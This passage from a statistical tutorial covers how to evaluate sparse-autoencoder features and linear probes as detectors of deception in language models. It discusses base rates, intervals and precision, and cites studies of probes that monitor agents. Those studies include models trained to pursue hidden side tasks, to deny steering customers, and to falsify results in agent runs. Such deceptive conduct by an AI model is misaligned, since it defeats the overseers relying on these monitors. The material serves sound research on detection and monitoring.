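All three detect deception equally well when deceptive and honest prompts keep their usual wording. When the wording changes, the word feature misses 94% of deceptive prompts and the deception feature misses only 22%. The objection about coupling therefore holds for usefulness in familiar text, but a researcher who names a feature "reasoning" or "deception" is claiming more than that. Ma and colleagues don't rule out features that combine words with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

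They also give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might favor words. In their simplified model, the activations on reasoning text are

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring word and g varies at random over many other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. The SAE's penalty on total feature activity reduces the size of every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1 and the reduction is 0.1. The word's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.9, so most of it survives. If g covers 100 directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.1 each, and only about 15% of their total squared size survives. With 900 directions, they are typically about 0.03, and about 0.04% survives. The argument assumes that the SAE already has ideal directions to work with and leaves out how it learns them. It makes word features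 more plausible, but the evidence that they are common has to come from the experiments.

### A feature for failure that was a feature for keys

Two sets can match in length, format and source and still differ in a way that determines the result. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features that separate GPT-2's failures from its successes on a simple task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated 300 such prompts from four templates, varying the names, places and objects. GPT-2 completed 239 correctly and 61 incorrectly.

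The feature that differed most had a mean activation of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes, a ratio of about 56. It fired on 42 of the 61 failures (a hit rate of 69%) and 3 of the 239 successes (a background rate of 1.3%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 55. Its automatic label refers to cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of a word.

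One of the eight objects in the prompts was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned them (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature fired on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same counts as among the keys prompts, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe it as essentially silent on the rest. It seems to fire on every prompt with keys, whether the model succeeds or fails, and on no others. If so, it fires equally often on failures and successes among the keys prompts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 for failure. A comparison set of successful prompts with the same mix of objects would have shown this.

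Further checks also weakened the original explanation:

- Removing the feature's contribution from the model's activations did not rescue the keys prompts. Accuracy on them went from 6.7% to 4.4%.
- Across five randomly generated sets of prompts, the failure rate with keys stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature ranked first in only one set.
- Without the keys prompts, the number of features that differed significantly between failures and successes dropped from 146 to 5.
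- A classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one that used the 100 strongest features, with scores of 0.929 and 0.927 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The keys feature alone scored 0.839.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the word "keys" does affect GPT-2, but that this feature is not enough on its own to cause the effect. They leave open the possibility that the cause lies in an earlier layer or in several features together.

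A feature can also pass a comparison with a base rate and have no measurable effect of the expected kind. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) paired each SAE feature with the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature fired, relative to the token's overall frequency. Requiring the token to be more than four times as common as usual rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless features. Among the most strongly associated real features, however, removing the feature specifically harmed the model's prediction of the paired token in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control features with similar activity. The association was therefore informative, but far from proof that the model uses the feature for that token.

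### Near misses

The keys feature's label is also doubtful, because the feature fires on keys that one person hands to another in a story with no cryptography. Inputs that almost fit a label are good for exposing this kind of error. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried such inputs on SAE features from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

| Automatic label | What else the feature fires on |
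|---|---|
| References to coffee | "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | exposure in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | "cup of poison" |

The first two features seem to respond to the letters "coff" and "mor". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the coffee feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The drinks feature responds mostly to what follows phrases such as "cup of" and doesn't fire on the word "coffee" by itself.

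"Coffin" is rare in ordinary text, so a general random set might suggest that the coffee feature almost never fires by mistake. Some errors are easy to find with general text, though. Another feature in the study is labeled as being about climate change but is active on 96.67% of tokens.

A list of near misses should include similar spellings, second meanings of the same word and phrases that often accompany the concept, as well as related topics. For a different coffee feature, Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the activation rose at each level. This is good evidence that the feature responds to the topic, but the four levels differ only in meaning, so the test could fail to detect that a feature responds to the letters "coff".

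Inputs written for similar features can also serve as near misses. Llama's layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label. By their normalized scores, only two of the five lists activated the intended feature more strongly than the other four features. Each label might look accurate when compared only with random text, but the labels did not reliably distinguish the features from one another.

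Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate problems and say they lacked the resources for a representative test, so it is unclear how common such errors are. A researcher could measure the rate on near misses by writing 50 of them before looking at any activations, then counting how many make the feature fire. She should report this rate separately from the background rate on random text, because a combined rate would depend on how many near misses she wrote.

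### Sets that decide the result in advance

The quickest way to collect target texts is to take the ones on which the feature is most active. The hit rate is then 100%, because texts are included only if the feature fires on them. Shortening the texts can lower the rate a little, since a feature may need the removed context. Tian and colleagues kept only ten tokens on each side of a firing and excluded features that fired on fewer than 90% of their own shortened examples. With those examples as the target set, every remaining feature would have a hit rate of at least 90%.

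The newly written texts in their study avoid this problem. The model that wrote them was given a feature's examples but not its label. In early trials, adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general. Tian and colleagues also checked for copying. Of the pairs that matched a new text with an original, 3.1% shared a run of five or more tokens, compared with 3.7% of pairs of originals.

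Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a large SAE, but only 2,061 met both the 90% rule and the minimum number of examples, so the study probably over-represents simpler features. Features in larger SAEs fired on fewer of the new texts on average, so a hit rate from a small SAE may not apply to a large one.

New texts modeled on a feature's examples can be too narrow to test its name. If the examples for a "deception" feature all involve lies about used cars, the new texts will too, and the feature could fire on nearly all of them while missing every other kind of deception. To support the name, the researcher needs texts that fit a written definition of deception, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the feature's examples.

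The same problem arises when researchers select comparison texts because the feature doesn't fire on them. EleutherAI's detection score does this, which is reasonable because it tests a written explanation of a feature. A language model reads the explanation and guesses which texts in a mixed set the feature fires on. In fuzzing, a variant of this test, certain tokens in the texts are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Neuronpedia, an online catalog of SAE features, describes its version on its *eleuther_fuzz* page. The test uses 100 texts on which the feature fires, ten from each of ten activation levels, and 100 on which it doesn't. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on the two groups.

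The second group contains only texts on which the feature doesn't fire, so it can't supply a background rate, and neither can the score. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of the texts with firings and 95% of those without, for a score of 92.5%. Even if we treat its answers as correct about whether the concept is present, the two firing rates still depend on how often the feature fires overall.

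| Feature fires on | Detection score | Hit rate | Background rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of texts | 92.5% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 20% of texts | 92.5% | 82% | 2.6% |

In the first row, among the texts where the feature doesn't fire, the 5% that contain the concept far outnumber the firings, so the feature misses most instances of the concept. A report should therefore give the overall firing rate alongside a detection score.

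Randomly chosen texts on which the feature doesn't fire are also too easy a test of an explanation. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but random texts seldom contain "stop", so they rarely expose the mistake. EleutherAI suggests using texts that activate similar features as harder comparisons, which would serve the same purpose as the near misses above.

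A researcher who uses a random set to filter features also needs a fresh one to measure their background rate. Suppose 10,000 features each have a true background rate of 3%, and the researcher discards every feature that fires on any of 100 random prompts. Each feature has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, chance of firing on none of them, so about 480 features survive. These features fired on 0% of the original prompts, but they will fire on 3% of new ones, the same rate as the discarded features.

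### Random sets that contain the concept

So far, the example has assumed that none of the 1,000 random prompts is deceptive. In practice, a random sample will often contain some instances of the concept. If c is the share of the random set that contains it, the measured rate is a mixture:

measured rate = (1 − c) × true background rate + c × hit rate

Solving this for the true background rate, with a hit rate of 82% and a measured rate of 3%, gives the following results.

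| Share of random prompts that are deceptive | True background rate | True likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 27 |
| 1% | 2.2% | 37 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 59 |
| 3% | 0.6% | 147 |

Contamination makes good features look worse than they are, and it affects the best features most. Even a feature that never fires on honest prompts would have a measured likelihood ratio of 1/c, so 2% contamination limits the ratio to 50. For a feature with a true background rate of 40%, the same contamination would raise the measured rate by less than one percentage point. The formula assumes that the feature fires as often on the deceptive prompts in the random set as on those in the target set, but it may fire less often on them if the target prompts are unusually clear cases.

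A researcher can correct the random set by reading the 30 prompts on which the feature fired and removing any that are deceptive, but knowing that the "deception" feature fired on a prompt may lead her to find deception she would otherwise have missed. Each prompt she removes lowers the background rate. She can guard against this bias by mixing the 30 prompts with a larger number on which the feature didn't fire and having raters label them all from the written definition, without knowing which ones the feature fired on.

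## Comparing the two rates and stating their uncertainty

The researcher now has two fractions for her deception feature, 82 of 100 and 30 of 1,000. Readers will usually want a figure that compares the two, and they also need a margin of error, because a fresh sample of prompts would give somewhat different counts.

### One number from two rates

The simplest comparison is the difference, the hit rate minus the background rate, known in medical testing as Youden's J. Where the likelihood ratio divides the two rates, the odds ratio divides the odds of firing:

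odds ratio = [hit rate ÷ (1 − hit rate)] ÷ [background rate ÷ (1 − background rate)]

The table gives all three for the running example and three other invented features.

| Hit rate | Background rate | Difference | Likelihood ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 3% | 79 points | 27 | 147 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 4.9 points | 50 | 53 |
| 55% | 50.1% | 4.9 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 80% | 19 points | 1.2 | 25 |

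The features in the second and third rows have the same difference, but one feature's firing is strong evidence of deception and the other's is almost worthless as evidence. Every percentage point counts equally in the difference, so lowering a background rate from 3% to 1% adds only two points to the difference, although it triples the likelihood ratio.

The feature in the second row misses most deceptive prompts, like the earlier feature with a likelihood ratio of 80. Its ratio of 50 can also be imprecise. If it fired on 5 of 100 deceptive prompts and 1 of 1,000 random prompts, one more firing on a random prompt would halve the ratio to 25.

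In the last row, the odds ratio of 25 is close to the running example's likelihood ratio of 27, but the feature fires on four out of five honest prompts, so its firing is only weak evidence of deception. The odds ratio is high because it also includes the evidence from prompts on which the feature doesn't fire. Those make up 1% of deceptive prompts and 20% of honest ones, so the absence of firing is good evidence of honesty.

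A fourth measure, the area under the ROC curve, uses the activations themselves. The curve plots the hit rate against the background rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random target input has a higher activation than a random comparison input, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Joining the points for the three thresholds in the earlier table (0, 1 and 3) with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94. The area doesn't depend on which threshold the researcher uses, so it doesn't show that the feature fires on 41% of random prompts at a threshold of zero.

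The area can also make a feature look weaker than it is. If the 5% feature in the second row is a plain on-off signal, its area is only 0.52, because most deceptive prompts tie with most honest ones at zero.

Some methods for removing a concept from a model select neurons by this area. One is AURA, which Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared with other methods in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. AURA selects every neuron with an area above 0.5 and dampens it by an amount that depends on the area. About half of the neurons unrelated to the concept would pass that cutoff by chance.

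A low background rate alone is as uninformative as a high hit rate alone. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. They checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences. Their "specificity" score is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, which is one minus a background rate. An SAE that activated at random reached the upper bound of this score, because two randomly chosen features are almost never the same. For the same reason, its hit rate on same-meaning pairs would be close to zero.

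Minegishi and colleagues advise using all of their metrics together, but suggest accuracy or F1 for anyone who needs only one. Accuracy seems safer. If an SAE had the same top feature on every pair, its accuracy would be 50%, which is chance on an evenly split set, but its F1 would be 0.67, which looks respectable.

### Intervals for the rates and their ratio

The most familiar 95% interval for a rate p̂ measured on n inputs is

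p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The 95% interval built from the standard error relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such standard errors for language model tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simulations, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time for tests with 100 questions.

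Background rates are a harder case because they are close to zero. With a true rate of 3% and 100 random prompts, the familiar interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, by direct calculation from the binomial distribution. The Wilson interval does so about 97% of the time. Its formula is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, notes that the lower limit of this interval can never be negative and that statisticians have recommended the interval for almost all sample sizes and rates. For the deception feature, the interval is 73% to 88% for the hit rate and 2.1% to 4.3% for the background rate.

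The likelihood ratio needs a separate interval. The standard approximation works with its logarithm. If the feature fires on a of n₁ target inputs and b of n₂ random inputs, then

SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

and the 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by it. In the example:

SE = √(1/82 − 1/100 + 1/30 − 1/1,000) = √(0.0022 + 0.0323) ≈ 0.186

The multiplier is 1.44, so the ratio of 27 has an interval from 19 to 39.

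The background count contributes 0.0323 of the 0.0345 under the square root, or 94%. If the researcher ran four times as many deceptive prompts and the hit rate stayed the same, the interval would still be about 19 to 39. Running four times as many random prompts instead would narrow it to between 22 and 33. As a rough guide, when the hit rate is high, 10 background firings determine the ratio to within a factor of about 1.9, 30 to within 1.4, and 100 to within 1.2. At a background rate of 3%, getting 100 firings would take about 3,300 random prompts.

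Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of 70 to 85 points for the difference. Nearly all of that width, by contrast, comes from the 100 deceptive prompts. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore decide which measure matters before choosing how many prompts of each kind to run.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for small samples, which also avoids a separate formula for each measure. It starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After k firings in n inputs, the rate then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The researcher draws a few thousand values for each of the two rates, combines them in pairs, and reports the middle 95% of the results. Bowyer and colleagues give code for the difference and the odds ratio, and dividing the paired draws gives the likelihood ratio. For the running example, the interval for the likelihood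 ratio is again about 19 to 39. For the feature with 5 hits in 100 and one background firing in 1,000, this method gives roughly 7 to 260 and the logarithmic formula gives 6 to 424, so the quoted ratio of 50 is compatible with anything from modest to overwhelming evidence.

### When no random prompt fires

If the feature fires on none of the random prompts, the measured background rate is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite. The usual interval for the rate then has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. A better approach is to find the highest true rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no firings. The chance of no firings in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

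| Random prompts, none firing | Background rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These are one-sided limits. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at about 3.7/n.

Finding no firings in 50 random prompts is weaker evidence that the deception feature is selective than the original result of 30 firings in 1,000. With no firings in 50, the true firing rate on random prompts could still be as high as about 6%. Dividing the low end of the feature's hit rate, 73%, by 6% gives a ratio of only 12, while the original result supports a ratio of at least 19.

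Supporting a claim that the background rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 random prompts with no firings. One firing among the 3,000 raises the upper limit to 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% would take about 4,700 prompts in total, with no further firings. A feature with a true rate of 0.05% satisfies the claim but has only a 22% chance of not firing on any of 3,000 prompts, so a researcher should plan for considerably more than the minimum. She should also fix the number in advance, because stopping just before the first firing would leave almost any feature with no recorded firings.

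### Tokens and prompts that come in groups

These formulas all assume that the inputs are independent. Tokens from one document are not independent, because firings tend to cluster. Prompts made from one template share most of their wording, so the feature may fire on all of them or none. Treating every token or prompt as a separate observation therefore makes the interval too narrow.

Miller measured the size of this effect on three language-model tests. Allowing for groups multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in different languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. The adjustment adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

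SE = (1/n) × √[sum over groups of (firings in the group − p̂ × inputs in the group)²]

If every group has one member, this reduces to the usual formula.

Suppose the 1,000 random prompts come from 50 templates with 20 prompts each, and the 30 firings are all 20 prompts from one template and 10 from another. The usual standard error is 0.54 percentage points, while the standard error grouped by template is 2.2, about four times as large. Subtracting 1.96 grouped standard errors from the firing rate would give a lower limit below zero, so a bell curve is a poor approximation here.

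Resampling does not rely on a bell curve. The researcher draws 50 templates at random from her 50, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 prompts from each, and recalculates the background rate. She repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that resamples whole groups this way. In this example, the interval for the background rate is 0% to 8%, compared with 2.1% to 4.3% when the prompts are treated as independent. With a hit rate of 82%, the low end of the likelihood ratio drops to about 10. The ratio has no upper limit because 13% of the resamples contain neither of the two templates that fire, so their background rate is zero.

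To get an interval for the ratio, she also resamples the target set by its groups and computes the ratio each time. If both sets use the same templates, she should include both the target and random prompts for a template whenever she draws it.

Bowyer and colleagues warn that resampling gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. In their simulations of grouped data, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. But no method can estimate a rate very precisely when only two templates fire. Writing more templates would help far more than generating more prompts from the same ones. Miller advises publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions, so readers would see that the "1,000 random prompts" came from 50 templates.

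If the feature fires on none of the 1,000 prompts, resampling gives 0% every time, so it can't show the uncertainty. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, but only if the prompts are independent. In the worst case, where all prompts from a template behave alike, there are only 50 independent observations, and the limit is 6%.

Anthropic recommends treating the unit that was drawn at random as the group. If a researcher samples 100 documents and cuts each into ten pieces, she has 100 groups, however many pieces or tokens she counts. Sometimes the important grouping is less obvious. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's keys feature has a hit rate of 42 out of 61, with a Wilson interval of 56% to 79%, but their prompts used only eight objects. If we resampled those eight objects with replacement, about a third of the resamples would leave out the keys, and in those the feature would hardly fire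 on failures.

### Comparing minimal pairs

Minimal pairs are also grouped data, but their grouping can make a comparison more precise. Suppose the researcher has an honest version of each of her 100 deceptive stories, and the feature fires on 82 of the deceptive versions and 61 of the honest ones. For each pair, she records whether the feature fires on both versions, only one (and which), or neither.

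| | Honest version fires | Honest version does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive version fires | 57 | 25 |
| Deceptive version does not fire | 4 | 14 |

The 71 pairs in which both versions behave alike give no information about which version the feature prefers. McNemar's test uses the other 29. If the changed detail makes no difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With 25 pairs in one direction and 4 in the other, the test statistic is

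(|25 − 4| − 1)² ÷ (25 + 4) ≈ 13.8

A result this large would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tries. Chandrahas uses this approximation when at least 25 pairs disagree, and exact coin-toss probabilities when fewer do.

Pairing also narrows the interval for the 21-point difference, from 9–33 points with independent samples to 11–31 points. The gain depends on how often the two versions agree. The same rates of 82% and 61% could come from 39 pairs that disagree in one direction and 18 in the other, which would be much weaker evidence, so a report should give both counts. If several pairs come from the same story, the researcher should resample by story.

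The effect is small even though the test result is convincing. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, and the feature fires on 61% of stories in which nobody lies.

### What two thresholded rates hide

Even with intervals, the two rates describe the activations at a single threshold. At a threshold of 1, two features could both fire on 82% of deceptive prompts and 3% of random ones even if their activations were distributed very differently.

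| Threshold | Feature A, hit / background | Feature B, hit / background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 83% / 3.1% | 93% / 38% |
| 1.0 | 82% / 3.0% | 82% / 3.0% |
| 1.1 | 81% / 2.9% | 55% / 0.4% |

Feature A's activation is well above 1 on most deceptive prompts and zero on most random ones. For feature B, activations on both kinds of prompt are mostly close to the threshold, so a slight change in wording or in the SAE could multiply its background rate. A plot of the activations on both sets would show this difference.

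Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with brain images. They usually color in the areas where the statistical evidence passes a threshold and leave everything else blank. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) show a real result in which only one patch on the right side of the brain passes, next to three other possible results that would produce the same figure. When the weaker results are also shown, the real response is fairly symmetrical. In the alternatives, the left side responds in the opposite direction, the left side doesn't respond, or the whole pattern looks like noise.

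Thresholds can also exaggerate small differences. Taylor and colleagues analyzed data from 47 people, removing one person at a time. One removal cut the number of visible clusters by 25%, and another raised it by 18%, while the full maps barely changed. They also compared the results of nine teams that had analyzed the same scans. The thresholded maps looked inconsistent, but the full maps showed similar patterns of different strength for most teams. At least one team's map did differ, so showing more data doesn't always make results consistent.

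Their remedy keeps the threshold, but areas that pass it appear in full color with an outline and weaker results fade out gradually. A report on a feature can do the equivalent by stating the two rates and plotting both distributions with a line at the threshold.

Interpretability research offers some evidence that the extra detail matters. Fereidouni and colleagues plotted the activations of neurons and SAE features on four kinds of news story. Some had almost the same distribution for all four kinds, and others had a clearly separate distribution for each. A few were far above zero for all four, so at a threshold of zero they would fire on every story, even where their activation levels differed by topic.

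The strength of activation was also useful for removing concepts. When Fereidouni and colleagues weakened each activation according to how typical it was of the target concept, SAE features allowed more selective removal than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant units off completely, SAE features did so in only 19 of 40.

They summarize the distributions with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On the news stories, the score averaged 0.37 for ordinary neurons and 0.71 for features of the larger of two SAEs. But any unit active on only one kind of story gets a 1. This could inflate SAEs' scores, because a feature that fires on a single text would count as perfectly separated. So a summary of the distributions can't replace the plot either.

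Readers need a plot of the two distributions to see whether the two rates would hold at a slightly different threshold. Two numbers are easier to read, and "82% against 3%" is the right summary for an abstract, which has no room for more. Taylor and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that weaker results complicate the story, by arguing that many weaker results are part of the story and a few add little clutter. Their argument rests on examples, but it seems right for features too.

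Another objection is that a shared threshold would make studies comparable without plots. Taylor and colleagues reply that the same threshold has different effects in studies with different sample sizes and noise. SAE features also differ in their usual range of activation.

A plot of the share of each set that exceeds each threshold is clearer than an ordinary histogram, because a histogram's bar at zero dwarfs everything else and the random set is ten times as large as the target set. A logarithmic vertical scale makes 3% and 0.3% look different. A reader can then read both rates at any threshold.

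## What a firing means when the concept is rare

The hit rate and the background rate describe prompts the researcher has already sorted into deceptive and honest. Someone using the feature as a monitor sees only that it fired, and wants to know how likely the prompt is to be deceptive. That probability is the feature's precision, which was 73% in the original two-by-two table. The same two rates give a much lower precision in traffic where deception is rarer than in that test.

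### From two rates to precision

Suppose that a share π of N prompts is deceptive, and write h for the hit rate and b for the background rate. The feature fires correctly on πhN prompts and wrongly on (1 − π)bN. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a firing is correct:

πh ÷ (1 − π)b = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [h ÷ b]

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds that the concept is present after a firing equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is about 27 for the deception feature. Precision is the odds after a firing divided by one plus those odds.

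| Share of prompts that are deceptive | Odds before a firing | Odds after a firing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1:1 | 27:1 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 1:9 | 3:1 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1:999 | 1:37 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1:999,999 | 1:37,000 | 0.003% |

If one prompt in a thousand is deceptive, a million prompts include 1,000 deceptive ones. The feature fires on 820 of those and on 29,970 honest prompts, so there are more than 36 false alarms for every correct one. For half of the firings to be correct, it could fire on only 820 of the 999,000 honest prompts, a background rate of 0.082%, or about one in 1,200. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take about 3,650 honest prompts with no firings.

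Even if the feature fired on every deceptive prompt, precision would rise only from 2.7% to 3.2%. At a threshold of 3, the feature fires on 40% of deceptive prompts and 0.4% of random ones, which raises precision to 9% but misses most of the deception. Uncertainty in the likelihood ratio also matters less than prevalence. The ratio's interval of 19 to 39 puts precision between 1.9% and 3.8%, while a drop in prevalence to one in 10,000 would cut precision to 0.3%.

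Even a precision of 2.7% helps a reviewer, because it is 27 times the 0.1% rate of deceptive prompts in the whole traffic. Reading 1,000 flagged prompts would turn up about 27 deceptive ones, compared with about one in 1,000 prompts picked at random. If a second check also had a likelihood ratio of 27, and its mistakes were unrelated to the feature's, 43% of the prompts flagged by both would be deceptive. Two checks that both respond to words like "secret" would do much worse, because they would make the same mistakes.

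### Arabic script at different activation strengths

A feature can have low precision and still be strong evidence for its concept, as the Arabic-script feature shows. Its overall likelihood ratio is roughly 3,300, but the prior odds that a token is Arabic are about 1:770. Bricken and colleagues also broke down the feature's precision by how strongly it fires.

| Activation | Share of tokens in Arabic script | Odds | Increase over the prior odds |
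|---|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | 1:3 | about 260 times |
| Any firing | 81% | about 4:1 | about 3,300 times |
| Above 5 | 98% | 49:1 | about 38,000 times |

When the feature is barely active, a firing still raises the odds that the token is Arabic by a factor of 260, nearly ten times as much as a firing of the deception feature raises the odds of deception. Three out of four of these weak firings are nevertheless on something other than Arabic, because almost every token in the data is something other than Arabic. A reader who saw only their low precision might reject the feature's name. If Arabic were one token in a million, the feature as a whole would have a precision of only 0.3%, even if it responded to Arabic and to other text exactly as it does now.

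The published shares determine the ratio of the two rates, but not either rate. Since the hit rate can't exceed 100%, the background rate can't exceed about 0.03%. The hit rate could be well below 100%. Bricken and colleagues found that the feature doesn't fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another feature fires instead. When the model splits an Arabic character into several tokens, the feature typically fires only on the last. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and an automatic score for Arabic script, but misses and false firings both affect that correlation, so it doesn't show how common each is.

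### Probes with a stated false-positive rate

Developers who use probes as monitors have to deal with rare concepts, and many report a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs on which the probe fires. This is the same as the background rate if none of the comparison inputs contain the concept. These developers usually call the hit rate "recall".

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception and set the threshold so that the probe fired on 1% of control responses from ordinary chats. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the area under the ROC curve against the control responses was above 0.998 on one model, and that at that threshold the probe missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset. A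 96% hit rate and a 1% background rate give a likelihood ratio of 96, so if one response in a thousand were deceptive, about 9% of alarms would be correct.

That calculation holds only for traffic that resembles the control chats. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) points out that the Apollo probe also fires on honest responses in conversations related to deception. A company that deployed it on discussions of fraud would therefore see a false-alarm rate above 1%.

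FAR.AI, another AI safety research group, has since trained probes on a much larger collection of falsehoods. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) labels 163,016 transcripts by whether the model states something it believes to be false. It then tests the probes on AI agents that carry out a computer task step by step, in some runs with instructions to pursue a hidden side task as well. The best area under the ROC curve was 0.987 on one set of such tasks and 0.980 on another. At a 1% false-positive rate, the strongest probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a separate language model did by reading the transcripts.

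The 1% here means something different from Apollo's. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless steps in the test itself, so it shows how the probe compares with other monitors on those tasks, not how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary use. They write that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments, and one of their design choices suggests the same. To get a score, they add a question after each step and read the activations on the model's answer. On the set with longer runs, general questions produced false positives, so they asked specifically about actions "towards a hidden side task". An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehavior to expect could not choose the question so well.

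The gap between the two rates can also depend on the model's role. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the instructions described the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 47. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, with whom the model behaves normally, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, a ratio of 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal when dealing with free customers, in which case its denial isn't a lie by their definition.

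Some published hit rates and false-positive rates can't be used together in Bayes' rule because they are measured over different units. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an area under the curve of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of the runs that contain falsification when the threshold allows 2% false positives, and 18.9% when it allows 1%. The hit rate is per run but the false-positive rate is per turn, so dividing 56.8 by 2 doesn't give a valid likelihood ratio of 28. If a harmless run had ten turns and the probe's errors were independent, the probe would fire at least once in 18% of harmless runs, and the likelihood ratio per run would be about 3.

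Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that researchers should choose the unit for counting false alarms based on the consequences of an alarm, which for an agent usually means counting per task. He tested probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. He counted each task as ten attempts, with a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the probe. One probe had an area under the curve of 0.922 on single attempts, but at a threshold meant to allow a 5% false-alarm rate per task, it caught none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt. For two other probes, thresholds meant to allow a 10% rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. Ten attempts per task is a deliberately severe test, and the 38 unsafe tasks fell short of the 40 Gao had required for a firm result.

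### False-positive rates on other data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a false-positive rate can depend on the comparison set. The Google DeepMind researchers trained probes on Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold using only short prompts, then measured errors on new short prompts and on very long ones. The ordinary short test prompts were coding requests, and the ordinary long ones were such requests surrounded by software code, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the hit rate on attacks and the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts for four of the probes.

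| How the probe combines its scores over tokens | Short prompts | Ratio | Long prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 86% / 1.05% | 82 | 0.9% / 0.5% | 1.7 |
| Highest running average | 89% / 1.01% | 88 | 98% / 13.55% | 7 |
| Sum of the maximums of 20 separate scores | 90% / 1.12% | 81 | 100% / 82.14% | 1.2 |
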